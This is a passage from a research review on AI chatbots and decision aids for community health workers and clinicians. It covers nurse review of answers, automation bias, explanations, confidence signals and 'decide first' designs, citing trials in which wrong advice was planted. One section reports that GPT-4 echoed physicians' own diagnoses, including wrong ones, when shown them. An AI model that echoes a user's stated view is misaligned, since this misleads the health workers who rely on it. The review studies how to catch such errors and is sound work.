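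By a rough estimate, the nurses could audit about 8% of the non-urgent answers if each urgent message takes three minutes, but fewer than 1% if each takes five. Seven per cent of 15,000 is 1,050 urgent messages a day. If 13 of the 18 nurses work seven hours each on a given day, they have 91 hours in total. At three minutes each, the urgent messages take 52.5 hours, which leaves 38.5 hours to audit about 1,150 other answers at two minutes each. At five minutes each, they leave only 3.5 hours for auditing.

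Auditing a sample can reveal a repeated fault, such as a wrong vaccination date, which developers can then correct for everyone, but it does little for a woman who has already received the wrong answer. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked NPR whether anyone would notice if the system treated an urgent message as routine. With an 8% random sample, the chance that no nurse would read that message is 92%. Auditors would be more likely to catch urgent messages if they sampled more that mention symptoms and fewer about diet.

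### How many nurses would a programme need?

A programme can estimate its staffing load with a simple formula:

Hours per day = questions per day × share handed over × replies needed × minutes per reply ÷ 60

In the field study, 20 ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions in 107 days, or about 0.75 per ASHA per day. At that rate, 1,000 ASHAs would ask 750 questions a day, and ASHABot would hand over 123 of them. The table assumes that a nurse needs four minutes to write a reply and two minutes to check an AI answer.

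| Arrangement | Minutes of work per day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Three ANMs answer each question handed over** | 123 × 3 × 4 | 24.6 |
| **One nurse answers each question handed over** | 123 × 4 | 8.2 |
| **One nurse does this, and audits 5% of the automatic answers** | (123 × 4) + (31 × 2) | 9.2 |
| **One nurse does this, and checks every automatic answer before it goes out** | (123 × 4) + (627 × 2) | 29.1 |

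If these guessed times are roughly right, asking three ANMs about a sixth of the questions takes almost as much time as having one nurse handle all of them.

Salumbar has roughly one ANM for every four or five ASHAs, so 1,000 ASHAs would have more than 200 ANMs, each spending about seven minutes a day on replies. The time needed therefore probably doesn't explain why so few replied in the study. ASHABot also interrupted each of them about four times a day with an unpaid task that somebody else might do.

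A paid nurse on duty would avoid this problem, but there would be no second or third opinion. If 37% of the questions arrived between 5 and 9 a.m., a nurse who started at nine would also find 46 waiting, or about three hours of work.

### Reviewers may approve wrong answers too

Checking hundreds of AI drafts a day, most of them correct, encourages automation bias in nurses. The closest evidence comes from CataractBot, the hospital chatbot on which ASHABot is based. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 weeks of live use by 318 cataract patients and their companions in Bangalore, India.

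CataractBot answers at once and marks the answer as unverified. It then sends the question and answer to the patient's surgeon to check that the answer is accurate and complete. The patient receives a confirmation if the surgeon approves the answer, or a message to wait for a correction if the surgeon rejects it. Hospital coordinators check the answers to practical questions, such as those about appointments, in the same way.

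These experts marked 65.6% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing knowledge base. The share of "I don't know" responses fell by about eight percentage points, which could explain part of the 19-point rise. The approval rate can't show whether the other 11 points came from better answers or from busy doctors getting used to tapping "yes".

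There is some evidence that the doctors did not just rubber-stamp answers. They corrected 14.8% of the medical answers, and a senior surgeon then reviewed corrected answers before adding them to the knowledge base. The surgeon rejected 85 of 290 and edited another 104, about two thirds in total, so the surgeon was clearly reading them. A rejection did not always mean that a colleague had made a mistake, since some answers applied only to one patient.

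Careless approval matters more because approval changes how users treat an answer. Ho and Jain report that telling patients their doctor has verified an answer greatly increases their trust in it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong and CHWs catch 40% of the errors when no one has reviewed the answers, so they follow 18 wrong answers. Now suppose a reviewer checks the answers first, and CHWs catch only 10% of the errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches half of the 30 errors, CHWs follow 13 or 14 wrong answers. If the reviewer catches only a third, they follow 18, the same number as with no review.

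Programmes could measure the problem by adding answers with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers approve, as long as those answers never reach a worker. None of these deployments reports such a test. ASHABot's ANMs avoid this bias because they receive a question only when the AI has no answer, so they have no draft to approve. They can still make their own mistakes, and writing a reply takes longer than tapping "yes" to approve a draft.

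### Delay sends workers back to the unreviewed answer

The field study strongly supports the delay objection, since ASHAs often overlooked consensus answers that arrived days later. CataractBot answers instantly, but a correction may come too late. This would be a greater risk for a CHW on a home visit, who may act on the answer within minutes. *CataractBot* (2024), a report on the earlier pilot, suggests that future research compare this arrangement with one that sends only verified answers.

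There are several ways to shorten the wait:

- **Deadlines:** if a surgeon doesn't respond to CataractBot within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. After six hours, both get a reminder. Experts eventually checked about 92% of the responses, but the surgeons were reviewing answers for their own patients, while an ANM could leave a question to 14 others.
- **Reusing approved answers:** when a new question resembles an old one, CataractBot can send the answer a doctor has already verified and ask whether it helps. This saves time but creates a new risk, because two questions about fever may look alike when one concerns a newborn.
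- **Replies written in advance:** expert-written replies like those in *MATRI* involve no wait, which makes them the safest choice for a danger sign, when even three hours is too long.

Some designers avoid handing questions over altogether. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, who often have little specialist backup. The LLM has instructions never to decline a clinical question and, if its documents don't cover the topic, to say so and answer from general medical knowledge. That may be reasonable for a trained midwife with nobody to call. An ASHA is less able to judge an answer with no guideline behind it, and if the question can wait, a slow reply from a nurse may be better than an immediate guess.

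### Workers may not want a supervisor to see the question

ASHAs liked ASHABot partly because it didn't scold them. Some had been told off for not knowing basic facts, and one ANM complained to the researchers about "silly questions" from experienced workers. If a tool passes on the questions an ASHA was embarrassed to ask a nurse, she may stop asking the tool too.

ASHABot doesn't share ASHAs' conversations with their supervisors, but some ASHAs didn't believe this. One typed a question about menstruation but deleted it because she thought the male field worker would read it. Another didn't ask about domestic violence because she feared that somebody could trace the question to her. Sehgal and colleagues found a similar fear among several ASHAs, who seemed to regard the study as a performance evaluation for the government.

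ASHABot's design also weakens the promise of privacy. ANMs receive the original recording of a spoken question in case the transcript is wrong, so an ANM could recognise the voice of an ASHA she supervises. Recordings made up 38% of the questions sent to ANMs.

Sending questions to nurses in another district would help, as would a clear rule that managers can't use the logs to judge performance. But complete anonymity can harm patients if it prevents a nurse from asking the patient's age or phoning about an emergency. A programme could instead let the nurse and the ASHA exchange messages without names, and ask the ASHA to share her number only when the patient may be in danger. ASHABot did not allow such an exchange in the field study, and no trial has compared these options.

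## Do explanations and confidence signals help workers catch errors?

A nurse's reply may come days after a home visit, so a CHW often has to judge an AI tool's answer from what is on her screen. Some tools add an explanation or a confidence signal (an indication of how likely the answer is to be right). In experiments with doctors, some of these features reduced over-reliance, while others seemed to increase it. In the most detailed study of CHWs, nearly all participants misread the explanations but still trusted the app more because of them.

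An explanation can help a CHW notice an error. Suppose a chatbot's advice is that a baby with a fever can stay at home because the baby is eight months old. If the baby is three weeks old, the CHW can see at once that the advice is based on the wrong age. But an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. If the explanation is a medical reason that sounds right and the CHW can't check it, she may accept advice she would otherwise have doubted.

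### What CHWs saw in a jaundice app

Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, interviewed 35 CHWs in rural Uttar Pradesh. The workers had 14 years of experience on average, and 28 had no more than a high-school education. Each used an iPad to photograph a life-size baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. A mock app then showed how severe the doll's jaundice was, with two visual explanations. The app contained no AI, and the researchers chose its results in advance.

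The explanations were simplified versions of LIME and SHAP, two common methods for showing which parts of an image influenced an AI's prediction. One shaded the influential parts of the baby's body yellow and the rest grey. The other showed the photograph three times, for mild, moderate and severe jaundice, with coloured squares marking the evidence for each.

| On the screen | Intended meaning | How some CHWs read it |
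|---|---|---|
| **Yellow shading** | This area influenced the prediction | This part of the body has jaundice |
| **Three copies of the photograph** | Evidence for each level of severity | One baby's illness over time |
| **Copies of different sizes** | Larger means more confident | Children of different ages |
| **"95% confidence"** | The app is 95% confident | A body temperature of 95°F |

Only one of the 35 CHWs effectively used the colour bar that explained the shading. The researchers changed the design several times during the study. When they replaced the colours with outlines and written labels, a few CHWs came closer to the intended meaning, but most still interpreted the circled areas as symptoms. One thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle.

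The CHWs sensibly interpreted the pictures using what they knew from public health materials, in which green means safe and red means danger. But although they all understood that jaundice affects the whole body, the pictures led them to say that some parts had more jaundice than others. When an explanation contradicted their intuition, they doubted their own knowledge rather than the app. One said "a machine can never be wrong", and many compared the app to a thermometer.

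The health workers still wanted explanations, partly to learn from them and partly to convince families that a baby needed a doctor. A convincing explanation would be useful when the app is right, but it could also lead families to believe the app's mistakes.

The researchers did not measure over-reliance, because they did not count how many wrong diagnoses the CHWs would accept. LIME and SHAP are tools for AI developers, so the results are better evidence about these pictures than about explanations in general.

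"Explorable" explanations, which let users test their expectations of an AI against what it does, may work better. *ASHABot* describes work on them with ASHAs by Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2024). With a jaundice app, for example, a CHW might photograph the same baby beside a window and under a yellow bulb to see whether the result changed. If it did, she would know to watch for that weakness on later visits. *ASHABot* reports that these explanations reduced over-reliance, but it doesn't say by how much.

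### Do heatmaps expose an AI's mistakes?

Marking the right place on a medical image can help doctors, who have the training to interpret it. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice came with a mark showing the area the prediction was based on. This result alone doesn't show whether such marks help when the AI is wrong.

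In an early test of this, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia too often in patients aged 80 or over. This advice reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

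The heatmaps could have revealed the bias, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps. That was a slightly smaller drop than without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

In a newer, more encouraging experiment in Milan, radiologists followed wrong AI advice about half as often when it came with heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the wrong advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), compared with 32 of 180 (17.8%) with heatmaps. The rate fell most among the least experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

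The heatmaps may not explain all of the improvement. Every radiologist read the mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. By the last round they had already seen the same images twice and may have become more suspicious of the AI. The heatmaps may also have contained an artificial clue. If the researchers altered the model's recommendation but kept its original heatmap, the two could contradict each other. When a real AI makes a mistake, both come from the same faulty prediction.

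Written explanations may carry a greater risk of over-reliance. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations, heatmaps and a combination of the two. Both the AI's advice and its explanations were sometimes wrong. The written explanations led to over-reliance, and adding heatmaps reduced it. Chatbots that answer CHWs' questions can usually explain their advice only in words.

### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses?

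The wording of an LLM's explanation can matter a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group of 24 worked without an LLM. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a plain answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's own mistakes.

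| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy compared with no LLM (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain answer** | 24 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| **List of five** | 30 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| **Step by step** | 23 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

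"Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice. Some cells show a range because Spitzer and colleagues reported separately on cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

The list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right one appeared further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

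Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those shown the list (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 16.3) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The figures support this in comparison with the list, but not with the plain answer. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong advice with step-by-step reasoning and about 28% (calculated from the paper's percentages) with the plain answer. Calibrated trust was roughly 60 percentage points in both groups, compared with at most 24 points, and possibly about zero, with the list.

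Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain answer partly because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned that way. But after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning. It may have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice, or helped them find the right diagnosis after rejecting bad advice.

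GPT-4 also made different mistakes in different formats, and its errors in the list may have been harder to spot than its four errors in the step-by-step version. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists with the list were correct 95.8% of the time and those with step-by-step reasoning 94.0%. A list may do little harm when its first item is right.

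The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so a survey of users would not have revealed the problem with the list. They had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, and a CHW would have more trouble finding a faulty step in medical reasoning. She would also have more to read, because the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain ones.

### A traffic light for each answer

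A coloured light is much quicker to read than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tested a confidence signal with 72 physicians who had completed AI training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases adapted from real patients and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The signal combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case.

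To set the colour, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The trial's registration defines the colours:

- **Red:** average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange:** average confidence is above that level but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models are 100% confident.

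Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If three models give ratings of 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75%, which is below 85%, so the light is red even though two of the models gave high ratings. Three ratings of 99% still give an orange light.

Physicians who saw the reminder and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six cases, including three in which ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. If the signals made no difference in the other three, the gain on the cases with errors would be about 15 points.

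This is better evidence than most for a practical safeguard, because the researchers assigned physicians to groups at random, and the reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. But the overall score does not show how many wrong recommendations the physicians followed, or whether they became more likely to reject correct ones. The trial also tested the reminder and the light together, so it can't separate their effects. The light probably did more, since a reminder about average accuracy doesn't help a physician decide which answers to doubt.

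The light may have looked more reliable than it would be in a clinic because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, which gave GPT-5.1 and the other models a fair chance of detecting them. An LLM's own mistakes are answers it generated as plausible, so models trained on similar material may fail to flag them. All three might, for example, treat an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without accounting for Nairobi's altitude.

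### When the traffic light is wrong

A confidence signal that marks a wrong answer green can do more harm than no signal, because it reassures the worker when she most needs to check. The signal's overall benefit depends on how many wrong answers it marks red.

Suppose an AI tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong. Without a confidence signal, a community health worker would follow 60% of the wrong answers, or 90. If a red or green light showed the tool's confidence in each answer, she would follow 20% of the wrong answers marked red but 90% of those marked green.

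| Wrong answers marked red | Wrong answers marked green | Wrong answers she follows |
|---|---|---|
| **120 (80%)** | 30 | 51 |
| **75 (50%)** | 75 | About 83 |
| **45 (30%)** | 105 | About 104 |

In this example, the light has to mark at least 43% of the wrong answers red to reduce the number she follows. It can also mark correct answers red. If it does this for 10% of the 850 correct answers and she follows half of those instead of 90%, she rejects 34 more correct answers. With the best signal in the table, she follows 39 fewer wrong answers, so whether the light helps overall depends on which mistakes do more harm.

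These rates are invented. The real rates can't be estimated from the trial's overall result, which combines cases with different colours. A programme could estimate them by taking answers clinicians have already graded, counting how many of the wrong ones get a green light, and testing how CHWs respond to each colour.

CHWs may also misunderstand what the colour refers to. Interviews about the jaundice app suggest that many would read red as danger to the baby and green as a sign that the baby is well. If a chatbot correctly advised taking a newborn to hospital at once and showed a green light to signal high confidence, a CHW might think the baby was safe and not hurry. A short instruction such as "I am not sure. Call the ANM before you act" would be harder to misread than a colour or a percentage. In serious cases, the tool could hand the question over when its confidence is low, so that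 the CHW doesn't have to interpret the signal.

### What can a CHW check at a patient's home?

An explanation is most useful if checking it is easier than solving the problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this idea with online participants who solved mazes with help from an AI. A person doesn't need to solve the whole maze to see that a suggested path runs through a wall. In one small exploratory experiment with 31 people working on hard mazes, over-reliance fell when the explanation made the AI's mistake more obvious. The researchers concluded that people don't follow advice they know is wrong.

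The medical experiments suggest that making an explanation easy to check is not enough. A heatmap over an irrelevant part of an X-ray is obviously wrong only to someone who knows which part matters. The clinicians in Jabbour's study should have known this, but the heatmaps did little to protect them from the AI's errors. They may not have looked closely, or may not have realised what a strange heatmap implied.

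A check also has to prevent enough harm to justify the effort. In the earlier example of when to hand over a case, following wrong advice did 100 units of harm. If a check reveals half of a tool's errors and the CHW would otherwise follow them, it prevents an average of 7.5 units of harm per answer when the tool is wrong 15% of the time, but only 1.5 units when it is wrong 3% of the time. As tools improve, workers therefore have good reason to skip all but the quickest checks.

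What a CHW can check in a home depends on the kind of reason the tool gives:

| Reason in the explanation | What she can do |
|---|---|
| **"The baby is eight months old"** | Ask the mother or look at the vaccination card |
| **"The child is not breathing fast"** | Count the breaths for a minute |
| **"The palms and soles are yellow"** | Look at them in daylight |
| **"The guideline says to vaccinate at birth"** | Compare it with a printed guide, if she has one |
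| **"The X-ray suggests tuberculosis"** | Refer the patient for another test |
| **"The model is 95% confident"** | Nothing |

The jaundice app could have offered such a check. Doctors who judge jaundice by eye treat yellow palms and soles in a newborn as a sign of severe disease. The app's explanation for severe jaundice therefore highlighted the hands and feet, but the CHWs had to work out from coloured shading that these were the places to check. The app could instead have displayed an instruction to look at the baby's palms and soles, although nobody has tested whether this would reduce over-reliance.

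Explanations are less useful for catching errors caused by missing information. A chatbot's reasons for recommending home treatment may all be true even if it never asked whether the child can drink. If the explanation also listed the missing facts, the CHW could check this one in seconds by offering the child water or asking the mother to breastfeed.

An answer can be wrong even if its explanation passes every check. Spitzer and colleagues note that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, meaning that the stated reasons are not what produced the answer. A worker who spots a false reason has grounds to doubt the advice, but even a true reason may have played no part in producing it.

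Source citations have similar strengths and weaknesses. A citation to page 40 of an ASHA manual helps only if the worker has the manual and time to open it, and an LLM can cite a real page that doesn't support its answer. It would be safer to have ordinary software copy the exact sentence from the guideline and show it beside the LLM's answer, so that the ASHA could compare the two without searching for the page. ASHABot already searches approved documents for relevant passages, so this should be feasible. But a quotation that is out of date or applies to a different age group could make a wrong answer look official. None of these experiments tested whether citations help CHWs catch errors.

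### Language, reading and voice

Adding text to the screen may achieve little. In the interviews about the jaundice app, CHWs almost always read the diagnosis at the top and ignored most of the other words. Even when the researchers left only one picture and a written explanation, CHWs didn't read the explanation until someone asked them to. Many also misread −0.000010 as 10.

Translation can also change what a signal means. Okolo and colleagues called the app's result a prediction rather than a decision so that it would sound less final. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophecy". One CHW took it to mean that the result was uncertain and a doctor would give the real diagnosis. She understood the app's limits better than most participants, although the wording might have confused others.

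Spoken answers would help workers who find reading difficult, but they make some explanations harder to use. A listener can't glance back at an earlier step or compare five diagnoses side by side, and she can't see a traffic-light signal if her phone is in her pocket. A spoken explanation would probably have to be short, with one reason and one thing to check. Sehgal and colleagues warn that systems designed for other populations may not meet CHWs' needs for voice interaction, low data use and simple technology. No published experiment appears to have compared how often CHWs follow wrong advice when they hear it with how often they follow it when they read it.

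Several ASHAs in Sehgal's study proposed playing answers aloud to relatives, which would also bring the family into the decision. If an answer were wrong, the ASHA would have to contradict a confident voice that the family had just heard and that she may have asked them to trust. She would be freer to reject the answer if she listened to it alone first.

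## Does making workers decide or check first help?

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the worker reads it, and the CHWs who tried the jaundice app mostly read the diagnosis and skipped the rest. Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they accept advice, by changing when the advice appears or what users must do first. In experiments, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but they also seemed to make people reject more correct advice. Almost all the evidence comes from doctors and the general public.

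### Three designs from a nutrition experiment

Doctors already used checklists and pauses for thought to interrupt hasty diagnoses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 American adults pictures of meals online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the questions.

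Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **Own answer first:** they made a choice alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **A short delay:** they waited 30 seconds while the screen said the AI was processing the image.
- **Advice on request:** they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
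|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people decide or check first cut over-reliance by a quarter, but they still did much worse than people with no AI on questions the AI got wrong. For the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance was 26% with this safeguard and 30% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

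Accuracy across all questions hardly changed, because forcing also led people to reject more correct advice, which mostly offset the gain from rejecting wrong advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The difference in preference was small, averaging 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for immediate advice, although people found the forcing designs more complex. In the Rajasthan experiment, the ASHAs' favourite version was also the one that misled them most.

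People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of their decisions that were fully correct rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% among the others. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give LLMs, notes that cognitive forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three designs, so a CHW programme would have to choose on practical grounds. A 30-second delay would take little of an ASHA's time, since those in the ASHABot study asked less than one clinical question a day. But she might spend the 30 seconds talking to the mother instead of thinking about the answer. When advice was available on request at Penda, officers often didn't click the button for cases that looked familiar. Researchers have tested the remaining design, in which workers give their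 own answer before seeing the AI's, much more thoroughly with clinicians.

### Advice before or after a clinician's own answer

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. The results below cover the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least, so the right answer was fairly clear.

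| | Advice shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice followed** | 96% | 94% |
| **Wrong advice followed** | 38% | 34% |
| **Calibrated trust** | 58 points | 60 points |

Recording an answer first made the radiologists slightly less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Across the whole study, the AI was correct on 94% of findings. At that accuracy, based on the figures in the table, deciding first would prevent about two mistakes per 1,000 findings but add about 19. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they show how a cautious design can do harm when the tool is very accurate.

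Radiologists who decided first changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, and they found its advice less useful than those who saw it immediately did. Deciding first took no extra time, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image. It also made little difference to urgent findings. Radiologists reported 65% of those the AI flagged when they decided first, and 67% when they saw its advice immediately.

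A randomised trial with doctors also found no overall advantage in deciding first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% for their own first answers. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Those who answered first took about a minute longer per case, though this difference was also uncertain.

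GPT-4 did well on these cases without any help, so the trial mostly tested how well physicians used good advice. The trial did not report how often they followed wrong advice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which likewise found that clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when clinician and AI worked in sequence.

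The case for deciding first is stronger when the AI is wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a 2026 study, with nearly 800 participants, of AI advice on skin disease. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The article doesn't give the size of the effect.

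Two other experiments show how much the protection can vary, although neither had a group that saw the advice first:

- **Kidney specialists and other doctors:** Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, had 53 participants diagnose difficult cases before seeing GPT-5's suggestions. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This is not an over-reliance rate, because the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right. Participants also failed to correct 93 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis.
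- **Physicians who saw citations:** *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians who answered alone and then with an LLM. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They did so in 92% of cases when the LLM's advice had no supporting citation, but in only 35% when it had one.

The study in Kano came closest to testing this design on CHWs. Its community health extension workers wrote a care plan before seeing the LLM's feedback, but they still barely distinguished good recommendations from bad. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order mattered.

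Deciding first therefore helps most when a CHW is often right and her tool is unreliable. It could do more harm than good when she makes many mistakes alone and the tool is good.

### Should the AI see the worker's answer?

A second opinion is less useful if the person giving it has already read the first. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, but in the group where physicians answered first, GPT-4 received their answers along with the case. GPT-4's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of those cases, compared with 3% of cases where it had not seen the physician's answers.

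GPT-4 seems to have copied some of the physicians' ideas, including any that were wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes how this influence can make the AI's advice better or worse. If a community health worker wrongly suspects a cold and says so, the AI could agree mainly because she mentioned it, and she could become more confident in her mistake.

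The app could avoid this by saving the CHW's decision on her phone and sending the LLM only the patient's age, symptoms and examination findings. Ordinary software could then show the two answers side by side. Recording her decision would take her only a few seconds, but none of these studies tested this design. The LLM would also lack any useful fact that she had included only in her reasoning.

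### How silence causes errors of omission

Some tools, such as AI Consult, give advice only when they detect a possible mistake. Others hide an answer when it might be wrong. With both designs, workers see less bad advice and spend less time reading, but they may take a lack of advice to mean that nothing is wrong.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the second design with 259 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They handled three cases alone, then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each condition.

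Half of the clinicians saw the AI's wrong predictions, while the others saw a message in their place that the model "defers to you". Clinicians in the second group had to confirm beforehand that this message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. The table covers the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

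| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct treatment decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Unneeded treatments given** | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Needed treatments missed** | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still read the message as "no disease", or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. A CHW could make the same mistake if an app showed that malaria was likely and showed no prediction for pneumonia.

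The AI had larger effects on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than physicians. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 18 points, compared with 10 for physicians. Withholding the predictions recovered 13 of the 18 points, but both groups still missed needed treatments about 10 points more often than they had without AI. This increase was 2 points for clinicians who had used decision support before and 13 for those who hadn't. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors.

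A tool that speaks up only about possible errors may create a stronger false sense of safety, because it gives no sign that it has missed something. The error rates of Lyell's medical students (8.3% with a correct warning, 77.8% when the software stayed silent and 49.1% with no software) show how good such a tool has to be. If *s* is the share of dangerous prescriptions it flags, it reduces missed problems only if:

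8.3*s* + 77.8(1 − *s*) < 49.1

The software therefore has to flag more than 41% of the dangerous prescriptions for students to miss fewer of them than they would without it. If it flagged 80%, students would miss about 22% overall, less than half as many as without it. Of those they still missed, 70% would be prescriptions the software hadn't flagged. The calculation assumes that students would respond to an unflagged prescription in the same way however reliable the software was, but they would probably trust a more reliable tool more.

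Advice given up front has the opposite weakness. The worker sees an answer for every patient, so she is less likely to miss something the tool has detected, but she also sees all of its wrong answers before she has thought about the case. As a compromise, the tool could show nothing until she has decided, then list what it has and hasn't checked, such as "Malaria checked. Pneumonia not checked: no breathing rate." This would take a few seconds to read and might keep her from assuming that no alert means her decision is right. Clinicians in Jabbour's study had a similar warning and still missed more treatments, so a programme would have to test this design.

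### Requiring an examination finding first

An app can also withhold advice until the worker enters a relevant finding, such as the child's breathing rate. This makes her look at the patient before she sees the advice. It may also prevent a wrong answer by giving the tool a fact it would otherwise lack, whereas the other designs try to help her reject a wrong answer.

The evidence on checking first is indirect. Buçinca and colleagues list checklists as a cognitive forcing method but didn't test one. The simplified tool and training in the Democratic Republic of Congo led CHWs to check for danger signs more often, but those CHWs worked without AI, so nobody knows whether better examinations would help them catch an AI's mistakes.

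Counting a child's breaths takes a minute, so requiring a count before each of 1,000 answers would add almost 17 hours of work. The app should ask for a count only when the answer depends on it, and not, for example, when a CHW asks about contraceptive pills.

A strict requirement can also block correct advice. If the baby won't stop crying or the CHW has no timer, she can't count the breaths reliably and the app won't give advice. She might type a plausible number to get past the screen, which is worse than leaving it blank because the tool would then base its advice on an invented finding. To discourage this, the app could time the minute and ask her to tap the screen for each breath. It should also offer an "I could not check" option that hands the case to a nurse or advises a referral. The app should never delay the instruction to refer a child with a danger sign.

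### Practice with planted errors
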